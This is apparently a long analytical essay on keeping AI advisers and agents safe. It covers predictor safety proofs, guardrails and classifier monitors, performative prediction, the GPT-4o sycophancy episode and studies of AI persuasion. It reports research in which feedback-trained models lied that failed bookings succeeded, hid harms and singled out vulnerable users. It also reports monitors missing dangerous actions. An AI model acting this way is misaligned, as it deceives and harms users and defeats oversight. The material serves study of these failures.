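Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals, but Bengio and colleagues accept part of the critics' objection to Drexler. Someone could create an agent by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having another program carry out the answers. They suggest using a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, and they say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks.

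### A proof about the predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that the predictor itself is unlikely to be dangerous. Training would reward it for explaining a fixed set of data and never for what happens after people use its predictions. Developers also could not choose between versions of the predictor based on their effects in use. This is stricter than Drexler's proposal, which lets developers learn from users' reactions when they build the next version.

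The argument concerns harms that would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way, usually over many questions. Let *R* be the largest share of possible predictors that are dangerous in this way at any given level of training error. Let *C* be the most that training could multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most

*C* × *R*.

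For example, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The theorem does not establish that *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that dangerous predictors are rare because they need many coordinated errors, and that nothing in training directly favors them.

The argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and a planner could still find these mistakes by searching through many plans. The proof also leaves open whether an agent that consults the predictor is safe.

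### What happens when agents use forecasts of harm

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails that forecast the consequences of an agent's actions. These guardrails used ordinary language models, so the results are not a test of Scientist AI, but they show some of the difficulties in connecting a forecast to a decision.

The researchers tested four language models on office-style computer tasks and simulated household tasks, with and without forecasts from a guardrail. The guardrail forecast the result of each action that needed checking and sent risky actions back for revision. The table compares the two conditions. Safety and completion on the computer tasks are scores out of 100, and the last column gives the share of household attempts confirmed as both successful and safe.

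| Agent | Safety on computer tasks | Completion of computer tasks | Safe success on household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guardrail made all four agents safer on the computer tasks, but three of them completed less of their work. On the household tasks, only one agent safely completed more tasks. The guardrail also processed about six times as much text on the computer tasks and three times as much on the household tasks.

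Offering forecasts only as advice worked less well. On the computer tasks, agents consulted the forecasting model in 25 to 47 percent of attempts, and two of the four agents became less safe. Agents often ignore optional advice, so a model that predicts approval or harm may need the power to block actions.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts given to Qwen. Replacing the guardrail's explanations with irrelevant text raised the safety score by a further 3.5 points but lowered completion by 10.5 points. Reversing the forecasts produced a safety score of 90.1, but the agent completed only 13.7 percent of the available work. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so a high safety score is weak evidence that a guardrail works well unless useful work is also measured.

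The forecasting models often missed risky actions, especially several steps ahead, but poor forecasts explain only part of the problem. When the researchers ran each of Qwen's actions in a separate test environment and used the real result instead of a forecast, the safety score was 84.7, almost the same as with forecasts. Knowing the immediate result of one action did not stop the agent from breaking a rule later.

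Training a guardrail on long-term consequences may help. In the simulated driving tests in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), an agent succeeded 77 percent of the time with a guardrail trained this way, and 40 percent of the time with the best general-purpose language model tested as a guardrail. However, failures are clearer in driving than in office work, and the language models tested are now old.

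### Whether a second call to the same model is a separate service

If the same language model plans an action and then checks the plan in a second call, the second call can still count as a separate service by Drexler's definition. Trębacz and colleagues give a good reason to separate the two roles. Training rewards the main agent for finishing the user's task, so it may treat a permission check as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead, and developers can test how well it does this.

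Giving two calls to the same model separate roles does not make their mistakes independent. If the first call takes "cancel my job" to mean the job with the most similar name, the second may interpret the request the same way and approve the cancellation. A different instruction might make the second call more cautious without correcting the misunderstanding.

Anthropic's results are consistent with this concern. Its classifier missed 17 percent of the real actions in which Claude had gone too far, but only 5.7 percent of the artificial data leaks. The classifier and the agent were both Claude models, so they may have misread the users' requests in similar ways. The data leaks may also have been easier to recognize. A better test would have the classifier review the same kinds of mistakes by Claude and by another company's model, and compare how many it missed from each.

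Models can also be biased towards work that resembles their own. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which used Claude models to analyse code reviews by other Claude models, mentions this as a possible weakness of its results. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from its classifier's input, which may reduce this bias, but the input still includes commands that a similar model wrote.

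One remedy is to use a model from another developer, though the evidence for it is mixed. Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen as the agent and tried forecasting models from Google and DeepSeek. The guardrail still made the agent safer, but the agent still completed less work. The trade-off therefore did not come only from using one model twice, but the test did not measure how many mistakes the models shared.

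Different models can also rank options the same way but apply different thresholds. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge how seven AI models responded to possible investment fraud, then had a Claude model rejudge a sample of 250 responses. Both judges ranked the seven models in the same order on a main measure. But on another question, Claude found an endorsement in 20 percent of the responses and GPT-4o in 3.2 percent. If two such judges had veto power and followed the same written rule, one could block far more than the other.

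Even a human reviewer may miss the same dangerous commands that a classifier misses. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode's classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those, or about 5 percent, although they caught 13.6 percent of all the dangerous commands. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about sixteen. Adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. People who had to review only a few difficult cases might pay more attention and do better.

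A checker can also become more independent by getting its own information. After the safety organization Apollo Research found attacks that auto mode missed, Anthropic gave the classifier more facts about the user's project, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. Together with other changes, this reduced the share of Apollo's attacks that the classifier missed from 12 to 7 percent. An agent might wrongly treat a public repository as private, and a second call to the same model might repeat the mistake. If the system looks up the repository's actual status, the classifier can use that instead.

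## Whether systems change the approval they are built to predict

Suppose a travel service books hotels with river views for a year because its approval model scores them highly. The user gets used to the view, starts asking for one and gives low ratings to rooms without it. When developers train a new approval model on those ratings, it predicts the user's taste more accurately than the old one, partly because the service helped create that taste.

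The service would pass all three tests of external ends because the user still controls its goals, but it has helped shape the user's wishes, which it then follows.

Some changes in approval are welcome. A traveller who learns that a hotel has five flights of stairs and no lift may stop approving of it, and a service that never changed anyone's approval would have to withhold such facts. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The river-view example fits neither description well, since the service gave no reasons or false information.

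### How a forecast changes what it forecasts

Even a frozen approval model can influence its successor, because developers may train the next version on people's reactions to choices the frozen one guided. But freezing slows this loop, from 365 rounds a year for a model that retrains every night to one for a model that developers replace every January.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized the general problem mathematically. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

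One of their examples, a biased coin, also works for approval. Suppose 60 percent of users would approve of a hotel if they saw no forecast. The travel app displays its forecast, and some users follow the crowd. If the forecast is *p*, the share who approve is

0.6 + 0.3 × (*p* − 0.5).

The developers train each version on the approval that followed the last one:

| Version | Forecast | Share who then approve |
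|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 63.9% |
| 3 | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| After many versions | 64.3% | 64.3% |

The forecast settles at 64.3 percent, and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. The forecast is exactly right for the users it has influenced, so a developer who compared forecasts with outcomes would find no error, but it is 4.3 points too high for users who have never seen a forecast.

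A stable forecast also does not necessarily have the lowest error. If each user counts as 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, the average squared difference from the forecast is about 0.230 at the stable point. If the app instead forecast 75 percent, 67.5 percent of users would approve. The forecast would be 7.5 points too high, but the error would fall to 0.225 because users' responses are easier to predict when more of them agree.

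Ordinary training would not produce the 75 percent forecast, because it fits the model to data that developers have already collected. Developers could still get that forecast by releasing several versions and keeping the one with the lowest error after release. Bengio and colleagues' proposal for a disinterested predictor would forbid selecting versions this way.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that a repeatedly retrained model settles if a small change in the model has only a small effect on people and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise it may never settle. Suppose an app recommends a quiet beach because it predicts that visitors will love it. Crowds arrive and hate it, so the next version predicts disapproval and stops recommending the beach. The few people who still go love it, so the following version recommends it again.

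When predictions strongly affect people, there may be no single stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods can still reach a form of stability, whatever effect the predictions have. This stability prevents a runaway feedback loop, but a stable predictor may have changed people in ways they would regret.

A similar loop arises when models learn from text that earlier models wrote. According to a review of the field, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), retraining stabilizes as long as generated text makes up a small enough share of the training data. Drexler's idea of learning approval from the written record therefore becomes riskier as AI systems write more of that record.

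### Mistakes that nobody gets to rate

A veto also distorts the next model's training data. If a travel service wrongly predicts that a user hates night trains and vetoes them all, the user never takes one and so never gives a rating that would correct the mistake. A wrongly approved trip, by contrast, brings a complaint. Over several versions, the model can therefore get better at spotting bad trips while it keeps rejecting good ones.

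A successful warning can also make a correct prediction look wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions models that predict a medical condition so that doctors can prevent it. If the treatment works, the patient stays well, and a naive check would count the prediction as wrong. Designers of a travel service could learn how often vetoes are mistaken by offering a few vetoed but harmless trips to users who agree to try them, but they could not test vetoes of dangerous plans this way.

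### Advice judged by its result if accepted

Drexler's rule for advisers scores advice by its value if the client follows it, which is meant to remove the incentive to manipulate the client. The rule matters most when manipulation also leads to worse choices. Suppose an honest adviser recommends a trip worth 10 to the user, who has a 50 percent chance of accepting. A manipulative adviser pushes a trip worth 8, which the user has a 90 percent chance of accepting. The approval scores in the last row are a model's predictions of how the user will react on reading the advice.

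| | Honest advice | Manipulative advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 50% | 90% |
| Value if accepted | 10 | 8 |
| Expected result | 5 | 7.2 |
| Score on condition of acceptance | 10 | 8 |
| Predicted approval of the advice | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Judged by expected results, manipulation wins. Drexler's rule reverses the order.

On these figures, the user is better off with the manipulative adviser (7.2 against 5), and the rule gives up 2.2 points of expected value to leave the decision with the user. But the comparison depends on the adviser valuing trips correctly. Drexler argues in his report for the Future of Humanity Institute that an adviser optimized for results will distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks to get fallible clients to do what it calculates is best. The client then has no sound basis for noticing if the calculation is wrong.

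The rule does not specify how to estimate the value of a trip. If developers use the approval score in the last row as their estimate, the manipulative advice again scores higher, 0.9 to 0.5, even though nobody has rewarded the adviser for having its advice followed.

Waiting until after the trip only partly helps, because advice can also change how people judge the result. Suppose the adviser says that experienced travellers prefer noisy, authentic neighbourhoods, and the user then rates the trip 11 instead of 8. Drexler's rule would favor this manipulative advice, because the rule scores advice as if the user will accept it, and the higher rating raises that score. The rule removes the incentive to influence whether clients accept advice, but not the incentive to influence what they count as a good result.

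Developers also see results only for people who followed the advice. Suppose a trip would benefit half the users by 10 points each and the rest by 4. If everyone goes, the average benefit is 7. If the adviser discourages the half who would benefit less, the average among those who go rises to 10, but the others each miss a benefit of 4. To apply Drexler's rule properly, developers would have to estimate how much the trip would have benefited the people who declined.

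Competition can still undermine the rule because, as Drexler warns, the most appealing advice is often harmful. He expects the main concern to be people who use AI to deceive others for profit and power, and he thinks effective countermeasures will probably also need AI that communicates with large audiences.

### User ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

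OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

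OpenAI used user reactions again when it decided whether to release the update. It gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one, and the results were good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update on the basis of the positive results, a decision it later described as wrong. If training pushes a model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, a release test that counts thumbs-ups will tend to reward the same fault.

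An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even an uncommon bad effect could reach many people.

OpenAI did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The case is good evidence that people's immediate approval can lead a model to behave in ways its developers did not intend. It provides little evidence about whether the model changed what its users approved of, since the update lasted only a few days.

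### Training against simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied a more extreme version of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

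In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers made them enjoy it at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. This comes closest to a system that changes people to earn their approval, though Williams and colleagues concede that the setup was unrealistic.

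Most real users would not reward such behaviour, so the researchers also tried a mixed population in which only 2 percent of users could be manipulated into giving good ratings. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the descriptions no longer said that these users were gullible.

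This kind of targeting is hard to detect from average ratings. If manipulation raises the ratings of 2 percent of users by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average rises by only 0.01. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has about a 13 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to reveal the targeting, since the model trained on the mixed population scored about the same on them as the original model.

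Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's benchmark scores. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the ticket and more often steered users away from booking, a way of winning approval that is harder to detect.

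The experiment used simulated users, some of them designed to reward bad behaviour, but evidence from people suggests that the underlying weakness in ratings is real. In the four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. People rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the conspiracy, and afterwards reported more trust in AI. An approval model trained on those ratings would score the misleading conversations higher.

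### Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

For years, social media companies have used predictions of users' reactions as a target. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on it for two minutes. Engagement is a poorer sign of approval than a rating, because people also reply to things they hate.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how far engagement and user satisfaction diverge. They collected the top ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in a single random order, so position didn't show which ones the algorithm had picked.

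The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Reading them made users feel worse about the other side, by 0.17. Users did not prefer the political tweets it picked, although earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the same kind of ranking increased the time people spent on the site, which was the company's measure of success.

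The researchers also built a feed from the tweets each user said they most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with the user's politics.

The audit measured momentary reactions, since users rated individual tweets as they read them. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports field experiments that changed people's feeds as they used them. Users who saw less partisan hostility reported about 5 points less anger while reading, and users who saw more reported about 5 points more. The reranking also affected how people felt about the opposing party. The changes in emotion were not detectable after the experiment ended.

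Neither change measurably affected how often people visited the site. A company that tracked only visits would have had no reason to prefer either feed, even though the two left users in different moods. It could also have reduced the hostility without an obvious commercial cost.

### How far AI can move opinion

Whether approval models can greatly change the preferences they are built to predict depends on how easily AI can change people's minds. Two sets of experiments from 2026 give very different figures for this.

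*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the political experiments, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved opinion by about 14 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

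AI's advantage came mostly from the amount of information it supplied. It made around 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, the number fell to about 12, and AI did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

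| Kind of persuasion | Change in attitude | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The two teams' results are compatible. AI can be very persuasive when someone discusses a policy with it, but in everyday use the policy may seldom come up, and people can leave the conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no sign outside experiments of the influence that the laboratory results suggest.

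Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A service that talks to its users every day could renew the effect before it faded, but the covert chatbot had eight weeks to do this and achieved little.

These results make it less likely that a travel assistant could change its users' political views without their noticing. They are weaker evidence about users' taste in hotels or their trust in the assistant, because people may hold weaker opinions about these things and hear fewer opposing arguments. A booking service also controls what its users experience, not just what they read, so a user who has been booked only into hotels with river views has no recent experience of other hotels.

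An approval-seeking system could also influence people without its developers intending it. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations with a language model shifted people's opinions even when the model had no instructions to persuade.

But people can like advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT liked the advice more than those who discussed it with another person, but neither kind of advice changed how much people gave. By contrast, when Hackenburg and colleagues instructed an AI system to seek donations, it raised giving by 21.3 percent of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 percent for professional fundraisers. High ratings for an assistant are therefore weak evidence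 of how strongly it is influencing people.

### Changing when people rate, and what they see

Asking users for ratings later exposes some of the bad behaviour that immediate ratings reward. A user who thanks an assistant for saying it booked a flight will rate it much lower after finding at the airport that there is no ticket. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction follows the same reasoning.

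But training on delayed ratings rewards a system for everything it does to the user before the rating. MONA removes this kind of incentive by having an overseer approve each step before seeing its results. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as long-term training improves. They trained over as many as ten steps and saw no clear increase in harm, but the training was too unstable to settle the question. Developers could avoid the problem by using delayed ratings only to check a finished system. If trips score 0.9 on the day of booking and 0.4 a month later, the developers know that the immediate ratings are misleading. But once they choose between versions by the later score, they are optimizing for that score too.

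Raters can also receive more information. The false claim of a successful booking earned good ratings because users could not see the error. A rater with access to the tool's records would have marked it down. This works for facts that a computer has logged, but it is harder to show a rater what an adviser left out, such as a cheaper flight.

Telling people that a system is trying to persuade them has had mixed results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a plain label had little effect on political persuasion, while disclosing the chatbot's intent and showing people its instructions reduced it. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which used AI to argue people out of conspiracy beliefs, announcing the intent to persuade did not detectably weaken the effect. A chatbot that gave relevant facts without trying to persuade did about as well. Disclosure may therefore do little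 against arguments that depend mainly on evidence, including false evidence that people cannot check.

### Asking people outside the affected group

Raters who do not use the system are harder to manipulate individually. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. It cannot target the 2 percent who are vulnerable. Outside raters also have not spent a year getting used to what the system produces.

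Independent raters can still make the same mistakes as everyone else. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had made things up. Raters who cannot check the facts will pass this weakness on to the model that predicts their approval.

Outsiders also don't know what a particular user likes. It would be sensible for users to judge comfort and price, and for outsiders with access to the records to judge whether the service was honest. The approval model would then learn two separate scores, so a high score from the user could not make up for a false claim. Instructions can also help. Costello and colleagues found that telling their model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories.

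### Keeping old versions for comparison

A company can keep an old approval model and have it score the choices of each new version. If the first version gives a trip 0.4 and the fifth gives it 0.9, the old model may have been wrong, the service may have changed people's tastes, or their tastes may have changed for other reasons. Keeping an old version also lets a company reverse a bad update. OpenAI could undo its sycophantic GPT-4o update within about a day because it still had the previous version.

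The company cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. It also needs a comparison group that the newer versions have not influenced. Suppose 40 percent of users say at the start of the year that a travel service should be allowed to make payments without asking. The company keeps a random group on the original version, with its permission settings unchanged, and gives everyone else the updates. At the end of the year, 50 percent of the first group approve and 70 percent of the second. About 10 points of the second group's 30-point rise would have happened anyway, and the updates account for the other 20.

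Those 20 points might reflect good experience with a reliable service or a year of reassuring messages that left out the risks. The company could show both groups the service's record of mistaken payments, along with the best case for and against the permission, and then ask them again. If approval among the updated users fell to the level of the others, missing information would be the likely cause of the gap. If it stayed at 70 percent, the users might have learned that the service was useful, though habit could produce the same result.

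The comparison becomes less reliable as people in the two groups talk to each other or use similar products from other companies. The company also has to start the comparison before the updates begin, because it cannot learn its users' earlier opinions by asking them afterwards.
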